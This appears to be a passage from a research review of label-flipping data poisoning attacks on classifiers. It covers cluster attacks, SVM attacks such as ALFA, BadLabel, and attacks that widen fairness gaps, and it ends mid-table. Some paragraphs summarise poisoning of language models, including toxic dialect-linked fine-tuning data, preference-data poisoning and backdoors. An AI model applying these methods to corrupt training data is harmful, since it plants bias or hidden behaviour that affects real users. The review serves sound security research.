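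*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of flips on a neural network by changing 20% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was still about 100% when the wrong labels were scattered at random, but it fell to about 80% when whole groups of similar digits shared a single wrong label.

They attribute this to the network behaving much like a nearest-neighbour vote. Its output probabilities roughly matched the mix of labels among the training images most similar to the test image. When they replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the network gave the correct label a probability of about 73% and each of the other nine about 3%. Such a network makes a mistake only where a wrong label is the most common one among similar training images.

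If that is right, the concentrated attack on MNIST used more flips than it needed in each region, because it flipped every label there. Flipping just over half of the labels in a region might have been enough, so the same number of flips could have covered nearly twice as many digits.

### Trees, forests and linear models

A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Each final branch, or leaf, predicts the most common label among its training examples. Pruning removes the later questions, which leaves many examples in each leaf, so a pruned tree should behave like the majority vote above. A fully grown tree can have a single example in each leaf, which makes it closer to one-nearest-neighbour. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, mislabelled up to half of one class in a set of DNA sequences. Fully grown trees made the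 same mistake on new sequences at about the same rate as in the training labels.

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data, so scattered mistakes mostly cancel out. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST with up to 20% of the labels flipped, while logistic regression, a linear model, lost 7 points at 20%. The study describes its label flipping as indiscriminate, so the result can't be used to predict the effect of a concentrated attack. If most of the labels in a region are wrong in the same way, most of the trees should make the same mistake there.

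Linear models combine labels from the whole dataset, so correctly labelled examples elsewhere can keep the boundary from moving much. When Gupta and colleagues poisoned one cluster at r = 2 in a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, the boundary of a logistic regression model barely moved, because nearby clusters still had the correct labels. A neural network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster. Rose and colleagues measured the same resistance of linear models in support vector machines. The resistance is weaker for a cluster at the edge of its class.

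Concentrating flipped labels in one cluster should therefore help the attacker most when the model pools labels over a region about the size of that cluster. If the region is much smaller, wrong labels affect only their closest neighbours. If it is much larger, correct labels from outside the cluster can outweigh the wrong ones. Scattered flips can still reduce a linear model's accuracy, as they did for logistic regression on MNIST, probably because a wrong label far from the boundary adds a large loss and affects the fit more than a correct one.

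### Networks that stop training early

Neural networks learn in small steps, and developers often stop before a network has fitted every training label. This is called early stopping. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that it protects against wrong labels under certain conditions:

- The examples form tight clusters of roughly equal size, and every member of a cluster has the same true label.
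- Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the label.
- The network has one layer of units between input and output, and that layer is wide enough. The width it needs depends on the clusters but not on the number of examples.
- The share of wrong labels is at most q in every cluster.

Let s be the smallest gap between the numbers that stand for two different classes. The theorem requires

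q ≤ s/8

If the clusters are also distinct enough, then with high probability the network will, at some point in training, give the true label to every example near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the gap between labels is 2, so the theorem allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. With five labels evenly spaced over the same range, the limit falls to one sixteenth.

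The members of a cluster have nearly the same features, so early in training the network gives them nearly the same output. Training pulls that output towards the cluster's average label. If the true label is +1 and a share q of the labels has become −1, then

Average label = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

This is closer to +1 than to −1 as long as q is below a half. To also fit the wrong labels, the network must produce very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that this requires its parameters to move far from their starting values, which takes many more steps.

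They also replaced half of the MNIST training labels with random digits. A network whose training was stopped early gave nearly all the training images their true labels, while one trained for much longer fitted the wrong labels and did worse on new images. However, random replacement is a mild kind of corruption, because the true label was still about eleven times as common as any single wrong one.

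A concentrated attack breaks the condition on q. In the example with ten clusters of 100, the theorem covers 250 wrong labels if each cluster has 25 of them, but not 26 in a single cluster, even though 26 labels are only 2.6% of the data.

Breaking the condition removes the guarantee without proving that the attack works, but the same theorem implies that a strong enough attack does work. Suppose the attacker flips 75 of the 100 labels in one cluster. The result is identical to a dataset in which the attacker's label is the true one and the other 25 are mistakes. If the cluster is still distinct enough from its neighbours, the theorem guarantees that the network learns the attacker's label for the whole cluster.

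Flipping 25 labels gives a poison ratio of one third, and flipping 75 gives a ratio of 3. Most group experiments use ratios between these (0.5, 1 and 2), where the theorem does not determine the outcome. The average-label calculation suggests that the prediction switches at about r = 1, as it does for an SRNN with frozen centroids.

Cluster size could also matter. Each training step reduces the total loss, and a small cluster contributes little to that total. In the simplest case, where clusters don't affect each other, a cluster with a tenth as many examples takes about ten times as many steps to learn. If a developer stops training early, the network may therefore not have learned anything specific to a small group, whether the group's labels are right or wrong. That could help explain why Gupta and colleagues found little damage to the smallest groups, although they didn't test this explanation.

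### Networks that fit every label

Many developers train a network until it reproduces all its training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10, using only the labels "animal" and "object". They labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made about 3% of all the training labels wrong, and trained a large image network until it had no training errors. The network then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected, even though it had never received a label that distinguished cats from other animals.

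Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this happens for any group that the model could learn to recognise if it had labels for the group. A simpler network didn't reproduce the result, because it can't reliably tell cats from dogs. A network whose training was stopped early didn't either, because it hadn't fitted the wrong labels. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture only for one-nearest-neighbour models, under a mild condition. It fails for models that combine votes, such as random forests.

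For a pure group, the conjecture predicts

Error on the group ≈ r/(1 + r)

The error rate is about 33% at r = 0.5, 50% at r = 1 and 67% at r = 2. A majority vote would instead give no errors at r = 0.5, a tie at r = 1 and 100% errors at r = 2. Concentrating the flips against a network that copies its training labels in this way doesn't raise overall error, but it determines which group has the errors.

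This seems to conflict with the result of Drory and colleagues, whose MNIST network was unaffected by scattered labelling errors. The results may differ because the two networks fitted the wrong labels to different degrees. Nakkiran and Bansal tracked a network as it trained on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. It gradually fitted more of the wrong labels, and at each stage its mistakes on test images closely matched those on the training images.

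Early stopping can therefore reduce or increase the damage from a concentrated attack, depending on how many of the group's labels are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, a network that stops training early may classify the whole group correctly, while one that fits every label gets about a quarter of the group wrong. If three quarters are wrong, the network that stops early may misclassify the whole group, while the one that fits every label misclassifies only about three quarters of it.

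### Larger models in the cluster attacks

Jagielski and colleagues repeated their cluster attacks on models with many more trainable parameters. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the small network with VGG-16. For the "large" models on UTKFace and IMDB, they kept the same network but retrained more of its layers. On UTKFace, this raised the number of trainable parameters from about 8,000 to 134 million.

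The table gives target damage in percentage points, averaged over the five most damaged clusters:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
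| IMDB | BERT, final parts | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| IMDB | BERT, all blocks | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

The attacks did more damage to the larger model in all nine comparisons, but they were not always more precise against it. At r = 1, collateral damage on UTKFace rose from 0.3 points with the small model to 2.9 with the large one. It also rose on IMDB, from −0.29 to 0.53, and was about the same for both models on CIFAR-10 (1.4 and 1.3 points).

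The figures for the large CIFAR-10 model are fairly close to the 33%, 50% and 67% that Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture predicts, and far from what a majority vote would give. The comparison is rough, because the clusters are the most damaged of 100 and may not be pure. The figures for the large UTKFace and IMDB models are mostly well below the prediction, perhaps because those models hadn't fitted all the wrong labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained the IMDB model for only four passes through the data.

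Choosing the most damaged clusters could also exaggerate the gap between small and large models, but a test on UTKFace without that selection found a similar gap. Across ten groups, flipped labels caused average damage of 13.4, 23.5 and 31.8 points in the large model at the three ratios, 2.6 to 4.2 times the damage in the small model.

Changing the model also changes the clusters, because the attacker finds them with a network like the developer's. With clusters from ResNet-50, the large CIFAR-10 model lost only about half as much at r = 1 as the small model did with clusters from its own architecture. A large model isn't necessarily easy to attack if the attacker can't find groups that the model treats as units.

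### Larger models and annotated groups

Gupta and colleagues compared models of several sizes on the same annotated groups, which avoids the problem of changing clusters. They used logistic regression and neural networks of various sizes on UCI Adult, four BERT-family language models on CivilComments, and three image networks on CelebA. The image networks were ResNet-18 (11 million parameters), ResNet-50 (26 million) and ResNet-101 (45 million).

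The table shows how much higher average target damage was in the largest model than in the smallest:

| Dataset | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 0% | 22% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but only relative increases are plausible. A gap of 89 points on UCI Adult would require the largest model to fail on nearly everyone in nearly every group. A relative increase of 89% means that damage almost doubled.

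Part of the increase could come from higher clean accuracy, since a model that starts out more accurate on a group has more accuracy to lose. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy after poisoning. At r = 2, DistilBERT, the largest language model, was less accurate than BERT Tiny, the smallest, on 21 of the 32 CivilComments groups. On CelebA, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight groups. The smallest model would thus have been the better choice for most of these groups under this attack.

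The models differed most on a group of 314 nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists. At r = 2, BERT Tiny lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on the group and BERT Medium lost 82. The test set contains about 150 such comments, so chance in the choice of test comments can't explain an 80-point gap. But the models differed this much on few groups. In a group of 3,111 toxic comments that mention Black people, damage varied by at most 22 points between models.

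Two thirds of the labels in the group of 314 comments were wrong, so a model that copied them would have a 67% error rate. BERT Medium did worse than that, behaving more like a majority vote over the group's labels, while BERT Tiny hardly learned the wrong label. One explanation is that BERT Tiny could not separate these comments from other nontoxic ones, so the correct labels on those other comments kept its predictions right. BERT Medium, on this explanation, could separate them and learned the wrong label for most of the group.

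Model size made little difference for large groups. At r = 2, damage to the largest groups differed between models by only about 2 points on CivilComments and about 1 point on CelebA. In groups this large, the wrong labels make up a substantial part of the dataset, so they can shift the predictions of even a small, inflexible model. Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups, but CelebA has too few of these to show a clear pattern.

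The evidence that model size itself affects the damage is strongest for UCI Adult and weakest for CelebA. The three ResNets are the most closely matched models apart from size, and at r = 1 the largest was damaged no more than the smallest. DistilBERT, however, was trained differently from the other BERT models, so its results may not be due to size alone.

### Newer language models and vision transformers

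Few researchers seem to have tested label flipping in groups on large language models or on vision transformers, which are image models built in a similar way. The attacker in *(A)iSpy* made a vision transformer misclassify nearly all of one cluster, but used malicious training software rather than corrupted data.

The study closest to a group attack on a language model is *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* by Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions plus a small number of African American Vernacular English prompts paired with toxic answers. They then used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the models' answers to new prompts.

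They conclude that the larger model is more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. These are the scores for prompts in the dialect:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
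| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 2.4 |

The larger model scored higher in three of the six poisoned settings and lower in the other three. Its score fell from 16.6 to 2.4 as the number of poisoned examples rose from 50 to 200. Abbas and colleagues suggest that these results reflect complex interactions between model size and other factors, but variation between training runs could produce the same pattern. The table doesn't show that either model is more vulnerable.

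Research on other kinds of poisoning gives no consistent answer either. *PoisonBench* (2024) corrupted the preference data used to tune language models and compared sizes within six model families. Larger Qwen-2.5 models were more vulnerable, while larger Yi-1.5 models were less so. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, and they saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments. A larger model could respond quite differently to an attack on a group, because the group's own correctly labeled examples counteract the poison. Few correct examples counteract a backdoor, since its trigger is nearly absent from the clean data.

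## Test error compared with other label-flipping attacks

Tavallali and colleagues found that their cluster attack raised overall test error more than the other label-flipping attacks they tested, or tied with the best of them. However, they compared it only with random flips and flips near the boundary between classes, and boundary flips are a weak attack. The experiments didn't include any attack that chooses flips by calculating their effect on the model.

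### The experiment

The four datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, pendigits (digits recorded as pen movements) and satimage (small patches of satellite images, labelled by type of ground). After each attack, Tavallali and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on the poisoned labels:

- an SRNN
- k-means, where each centre takes the most common label among its examples
- an RBF-SVM, which classifies an example by how close it is to each of K centres from k-means
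- CART, a decision tree that asks about one feature at a time
- OC1, a decision tree that can ask about several features at once
- AdaBoost, which combines many small trees and makes each new tree concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong
- nearest neighbour
- random nearest neighbour, which keeps only K randomly chosen training examples

They left out neural networks because they wanted models that divide the feature space into regions or are built around centroids. Most of these models pool labels, and concentrating the flips should raise overall error when labels are pooled, so this choice of models probably favours the cluster attack.

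The three comparison attacks come from research on accidental labelling mistakes. One flips labels at random. In the other two, the attacker trains either a forest or an AdaBoost model, about as large as the attacker's SRNN, and finds the examples it classifies with the least confidence. The attacker then gives each of these examples its second most likely label.

Tavallali and colleagues report that the cluster attack gave the highest test error by a significant margin or at least matched the next best attack. Rival attacks occasionally did a lot of damage, but none did so consistently. They show the results only as curves, and the text gives no error rates, flip budget, number of runs or variation between runs. Tavallali's longer work from the same year used flip budgets of 5% and 10%. The attacker flips randomly chosen labels within each cluster, so the damage could vary between runs,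 and a small lead over a rival could be due to chance.

### The best surviving model

The main figure plots only the lowest test error among the trained models for each attack and model size, where size is the number of centroids, leaves, RBF centres or trees. If this error is high, every kind of model did badly, so the developer couldn't have avoided the damage by choosing a different one.

The lowest error can rank attacks misleadingly, though. Suppose one attack leaves a single model with 10% error and the other seven with 30%, while another leaves all eight with 12%. The second attack looks stronger in the figure, although the first causes an average error of 27.5%. The supplementary figures plot each model separately. Tavallali and colleagues say that the cluster attack raised the error of all the models more than the other attacks did, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain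 its lead.

The measure also limits how much damage the figure can show. Nearest neighbour is one of the eight models, and flipping 5% of the labels should raise its error by about 5 points, whichever labels are flipped. If the figure includes nearest neighbour at every model size, no attack that flips 5% of the labels can push the plotted error much more than 5 points above nearest neighbour's clean error.

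### Boundary flips are a weak rival

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tested random flips, boundary flips and two stronger attacks on ten two-class datasets, including a version of satimage. The stronger attacks are a simple rule that flips the examples furthest from the boundary first, and an optimised attack called ALFA.

The table shows how many labels an attacker must flip, on average over the ten datasets, before an SVM does no better than guessing. Each dataset has 300 training examples. An RBF kernel lets an SVM draw curved boundaries instead of straight ones.

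| Which labels the attacker flips | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary first | 72% | 67% |
| Random | 42% | 32% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27% | 20% |
| ALFA | 26% | 13% |

Flipping labels near the decision boundary was less effective than flipping random labels on every dataset. SVM training tolerates some mistakes near the boundary, so a wrong label there barely moves it. Two of the three attacks that Tavallali and colleagues chose for comparison are therefore likely to be weak, at least against SVMs.

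Flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the decision boundary first would have been a much harder test than flipping the nearest first. It is nearly as simple, and against linear SVMs it did about as well as ALFA. An attacker could adapt it to other classifiers by flipping the labels of the examples that a model trained on clean data classifies most confidently.

### The size of the training set

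In most of the main experiments, the attacker had four times as much data as the developer. On satimage, both used 80% of the dataset because every model overfitted when trained on 20%. Tavallali and colleagues say that the attack still raises error significantly when the attacker has no more data than the developer. They don't specify which examples formed the test set, so it is unclear whether the attacker's 80% overlapped with it.

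Small training sets may also make poisoning look more effective than it would be on the full data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested two attacks that alter features as well as labels. With the poison fixed at 3% of the training set, both did less damage as the training set grew. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues on SVMs with an RBF kernel, ALFA had to flip 8% of the labels with 100 training examples and 13% with 300. For linear SVMs, the share fell slightly. These training sets are tiny, so the trend may not continue. A small training set would also make the rival attacks more effective, so it probably affects the amount of damage more than the ranking of the attacks.

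### Choosing flips by their effect on an SVM

Biggio and colleagues use the simplest of the optimised attacks. They generate many random sets of label flips and keep the most damaging one. They are more likely to flip examples that an SVM trained on clean data classifies easily. They also draw a random boundary and are more likely to flip positive examples on one side of it and negative examples on the other, so that the flips together rotate the SVM's boundary. The attacker has to train a new SVM to test each set.

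With ALFA, the attacker looks for wrong labels that the clean SVM fits badly but a poisoned SVM would fit well. The attacker alternates between training an SVM on the current labels and choosing the flips whose loss under that SVM is lowest compared with their loss under the clean SVM. This usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds and takes about three seconds for 300 examples. Xiao and colleagues also tried to find the best 20 flips out of 300 by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

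On two synthetic datasets with 100 training examples each, ALFA flipped 20 labels and raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 3.2% to 32.4% on one and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, which first appeared in the journal Neurocomputing in 2015, assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the learner exactly. One of its attacks modifies the method of Biggio and colleagues to keep the set of flips that tilts the boundary most. (The published formula maximises the cosine of the angle between the old and new boundaries, which would make the tilt as small as possible. The attacker needs to minimise it.)

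In the same paper's "correlated clusters" attack, a cluster is a set of label flips that do more damage together, and the flipped examples needn't be similar. The attacker starts with several sets of one random flip each and tests random changes to each set. At each step, the attacker makes the most damaging change found so far, then discards the weakest set. If a set exceeds the flip budget, the attacker undoes one of its flips. Every test requires training an SVM. The number of tests per step is about equal to the budget, and the number of steps is at least equal to it, so a budget of 20 flips requires at least about 400 training runs.

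The attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* takes even more computation. To choose each flip, the attacker retrains the model once for every label not yet flipped and measures the error on a separate validation set. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs. Flipping 5% of 12,000 labels would take about 7 million.

Flipping 20% of the labels this way multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s. These figures are averages over ten random splits of the data, each with 100 training examples.

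The cluster attack avoids this retraining, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model the developer will train. This second advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the survey by Zhao and colleagues describes an optimised label attack that also works on models the attacker can't inspect.

### Label flips against neural networks

Scattered label flips do little damage to neural networks when there are few of them. When Lu and colleagues added mislabelled examples equal to 3% of the training set, accuracy on MNIST fell by 1.52 points for logistic regression but only 0.05 and 0.01 points for two neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the image network ResNet-18 fell by 0.16 points. An attack they designed that changes the images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, but it took 162 hours to compute on eight graphics processors.

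The label flips in this comparison replaced each label y with 10 − y. As written, this rule leaves every 5 unchanged and gives every 0 the label 10, which doesn't exist. It also doesn't concentrate the flips in clusters, so the results don't rule out a larger effect from a cluster attack.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, provide better evidence on concentrated flips. The attacker trains a network on clean data for 120 passes, or epochs, and gives every possible label of every example a score. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score for example i and label j is

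Score(i, j) = c(i, j) + α × sum over epochs of log p(i, j)

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label, α is a small constant, and c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. The attacker flips the examples with the lowest scores and gives each one its lowest-scoring label. These are examples that the network consistently considered very unlikely to have that label.

In a synthetic example with three classes, the flips formed clusters far from the boundaries, although this method doesn't require them to be close together. They probably clustered because a network assigns similar probabilities to similar examples, so a label with a low score for one example tends to have a low score for its neighbours. An attacker who only tries to maximise loss can therefore end up attacking clusters.

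The table gives the CIFAR-10 test error of a version of ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way. The "near boundaries" column gives results for noise that depends on each image's features and mostly affects images near class boundaries.

| Labels flipped | When error is measured | Random | Near boundaries | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Best epoch | 14.8% | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| 20% | Average of last ten epochs | 17.5% | 14.8% | 24.7% |
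| 40% | Best epoch | 20.1% | 21.1% | 41.2% |
| 40% | Average of last ten epochs | 35.2% | 25.9% | 44.3% |

Stopping training at the best epoch protects the network much better against random flips than against BadLabel. With 40% of the labels flipped, it lowers test error from 35.2% to 20.1% for random flips, but only from 44.3% to 41.2% for BadLabel. Zhang and colleagues found that the network learned BadLabel's wrong labels before the correct ones, whereas networks usually learn correct labels first. A developer would get slightly higher error than these best-epoch figures, because the best epoch was chosen by its test accuracy.

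By the end of training, the error under BadLabel was only about 4 or 5 points higher than the share of flipped labels, as expected from a network that copies its training labels. Each flip therefore caused at most about one error. BadLabel's lead over random flips was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at about 5 points by the end of training with 20% of the labels flipped.

These results suggest that the cluster attack could also beat random flips against neural networks, especially if the developer stops training early. But the smallest budget in this test was 20%, at least twice what Tavallali used, and BadLabel chooses its examples differently.

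### Flipping labels during training

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an attacker who takes part in distributed training and can choose new flips in every round. The attacker sees the current model and controls the labels of some examples in each batch. Let Δ be the gradient on the correctly labelled batch, with one row for each class. Changing an example with features x from its correct label y to label c has the value

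Gain = (Δ_c · x) − (Δ_y · x)

A flip with a larger gain turns the training step further away from the direction that would reduce the loss. For each example, the attacker finds the label with the largest gain, then flips the examples with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out. If the model is multiclass logistic regression and the server averages everyone's updates, no other set of flips within the budget turns that single step further from that direction. These flips may not be the best choice for raising the error of the finished model.

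Averaged over six runs, these flips generally reduced accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more than the same number of random flips did. This was also true for a two-layer neural network, even though the method was designed for logistic regression.

Access to more examples often helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger share of them. An attacker can flip 5% of a batch by controlling 10% of the examples and flipping half of them, or by controlling half and flipping a tenth of those, which gives more examples to choose from. Tavallali and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose any label in the training set to flip. A single dishonest annotator might not control half the labels in any cluster, in which case the cluster attack wouldn't work as planned.

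El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also mention a 2022 attack by Qingru Li and colleagues that uses clustering to choose vulnerable examples. The attack builds clusters by repeatedly merging smaller ones and needs access to all the training data.

### Which results can be compared

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | Computing cost | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavallali and colleagues | Training data or similar data | One SRNN | Highest test error or tied, against random and boundary flips |
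| Biggio and colleagues | Training data and learner | One SVM per set of flips tested | More damage than random flips |
| Xiao and colleagues | Training data and learner | 5 to 10 rounds, about 3 seconds for 300 examples | Error rose from 5.1% to 40.8% with 20% flipped |
| *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* | Training data and learner | For correlated clusters, at least about 400 SVMs for 20 flips | Effective on synthetic and real data |
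| *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* | Training data, learner and a validation set | 1,810 models for 20 flips out of 100 | Error multiplied by 2.8 to 6.0 with 20% flipped |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training data | One network, 120 epochs | 24.7% error with 20% flipped, against 17.5% for random flips |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Current model and gradients in every round | One score per label for each controlled example, no extra training | Generally lower accuracy than with random flips |

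The figures in the last column don't show which attacks are stronger. A sixfold increase in error could be from 1% to 6% or from 5% to 30%. The error rates also depend on the number of classes, because guessing gives 50% error with two equally common classes but 90% with ten. The SVM attacks used training sets of a few hundred examples at most, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

A 5% budget also lets an attacker affect more labels if they can choose again in every round. Over 200 epochs, that attacker can flip many more than 5% of the labels at one time or another, while an attacker who poisons a fixed dataset has to choose once, before training begins.

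Comparisons with random flips in the same study are more reliable because the data, model and budget are the same. ALFA needed fewer than half as many flips as random flipping to reduce the accuracy of an SVM with an RBF kernel to that of random guessing. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, BadLabel's final error was about 7 percentage points higher than that of random flipping. The paper on the cluster attack does not report the figures needed for a similar comparison.

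## Demographic groups and models trained under fairness constraints

Overall test error doesn't show which people a poisoned model misclassifies. Jagielski and colleagues report accuracy for a few demographic groups selected by recorded attributes (FeatureMatch) and attacked at r = 2. On UCI Adult, accuracy on Black women who had graduated from high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 100% to 60% for the most vulnerable group, people over 60 in a category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and by about 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

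The paper doesn't report how many test examples these groups have, and there may be very few. On UCI Adult, Jagielski and colleagues kept only groups with 10 to 100 examples. If 50 of the women were in the test set, the fall of 14.7 points would be about seven people.

The UTKFace group may be much smaller. The highest damage to any demographic group on that dataset was exactly 40 points at all three poison ratios, which would happen if a group had five test photographs and the model got two wrong each time. The clean model misclassified 15.4% of all test photographs. At that rate, it would misclassify at least two photographs in five about 17% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues take the damage on UTKFace as a sign that the network learns age and race from pixels alone, but so few photographs would be weak evidence for that.

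### Lower accuracy or a wider gap

In these examples, the model became less accurate on the group. An attacker can also widen the gap between two groups without making the model less accurate on the disadvantaged one. Suppose a lender's model approves 40% of the applicants in each of two groups, and everyone it approves can repay. If poisoning makes it approve another 20% of group A, who can't repay, group A's approval rate rises to 60% while group B's stays at 40%. The model becomes less accurate only on group A.

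Researchers measure such gaps in several ways. Two common ones are

Demographic parity gap = |P(f(x) = 1, given group A) − P(f(x) = 1, given group B)|

Equalized odds gap = the difference between the groups' error rates among people with the same true label, taking whichever label gives the larger difference

where 1 is usually the favourable prediction, such as a loan. The lender's demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 20 points.

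Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack to widen the gap between groups with little drop in accuracy. The attacker flips the labels of the poisoned examples, then adjusts their features to increase a loss function. This function treats the favourable prediction as correct for everyone in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one as correct for everyone else. Increasing it pushes the model to reject the disadvantaged group and accept the other, whatever people's true labels are.

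On synthetic data, the gap widened mainly because the model wrongly gave favourable predictions to more people in the advantaged group. It wrongly rejected members of the disadvantaged group less often than before the attack. The attack also worked on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to predict rearrest. On that dataset, wrongful rejections in the disadvantaged group generally rose. An attack designed only to raise overall error widened the gap much less. Solans and colleagues optimised their attack against logistic regression, and it was less effective against decision trees and random forests.

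### A 2025 attack on ordinary models

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) introduced the anchoring attack, in which the attacker picks a person from each group and adds many copies of them with flipped labels. The attacker picks people either at random or by finding those with the most neighbours of the same group and label. The second method amounts to targeting the middle of a cluster.

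Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, compared both versions with a new attack on three datasets and four kinds of model, with gender as the protected attribute. Their results give a rough test of whether aiming for clusters works better than choosing at random. Each attack generated 100 candidate sets of poison. When the attacker kept the candidate that gave the highest accuracy, aiming for clusters did better in seven of the twelve combinations and worse in four, judged by the equalized odds gap. When the attacker kept the most unfair candidate, random choice did better in all twelve. However, the cluster version gave identical results under both rules, so it probably produced the same poison every time and gained nothing from 100 tries.

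In Chan and Tong's own attack, the attacker wants the model to predict 1 for everyone in the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else:

1. The attacker trains a substitute model on the clean data and any poison added so far.
2. The attacker finds people whose predictions don't yet follow this pattern.
3. The attacker adds copies of some of them, labelled to fit the pattern.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the budget runs out, choosing each time which group to add to.

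The table gives the changes in percentage points for logistic regression. The anchoring results are for random choice, keeping the most unfair candidate.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Anchoring | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
| German credit | Chan and Tong | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Drug use | Anchoring | −14.5 | +38.5 | +43.9 |
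| Drug use | Chan and Tong | −24.4 | +78.7 | +83.4 |
| COMPAS | Anchoring | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| COMPAS | Chan and Tong | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

These results don't support Chan and Tong's description of the attack as stealthy. The attacker added as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones, and accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points across all four kinds of model. The attack's goal itself requires some loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, a model that predicted only from gender would be right about 51% of the time, judging by the mix of labels in the training data, compared with 55% for a model that predicted 1 for everybody. Smaller budgets do less damage to both accuracy and fairness.

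### How a fairness constraint magnifies a few labels

None of these models was trained with a *fairness constraint*, which a developer can add to keep the gap between groups on the training data below some limit. The constraint compares rates, so a group of 50 counts as much as a group of 5,000. Five changed labels shift the measured error rate by 10 percentage points in the smaller group and by 0.1 in the larger one.

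This lets an attacker cause many errors by flipping a few labels in a small group, and unlike in the majority-vote argument, the model doesn't have to learn the wrong labels. Suppose a model classifies everyone in both groups correctly, and the attacker flips five labels in the group of 50. If the predictions stay the same, the measured error rates are 10% and 0%. A simple model may be unable to fit the five wrong labels, in which case it can equalise the rates only by misclassifying 10% of the larger group. That is 500 errors, or 100 per flip. Without the constraint, a learner that minimises training errors can make at most two additional errors per flip.

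If the developer tolerates a gap of 5 points, the model has to make only 250 errors to meet the constraint. A flexible model could avoid these errors entirely by memorising the five wrong labels. The attack should therefore do the most damage when the constraint is strict and the model is simple.

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests this on logistic regression with limits on the equalized odds gap. The attacker adds examples one at a time, choosing the one with the highest combined loss and effect on the gap. In a weaker version of the attack, the examples must keep their original labels. The table shows results on COMPAS when the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The rows for chosen examples give the worst result among several versions of the attack.

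| | No constraint | Gap up to 10 points | Gap up to 1 point | No gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy (%)** | | | | |
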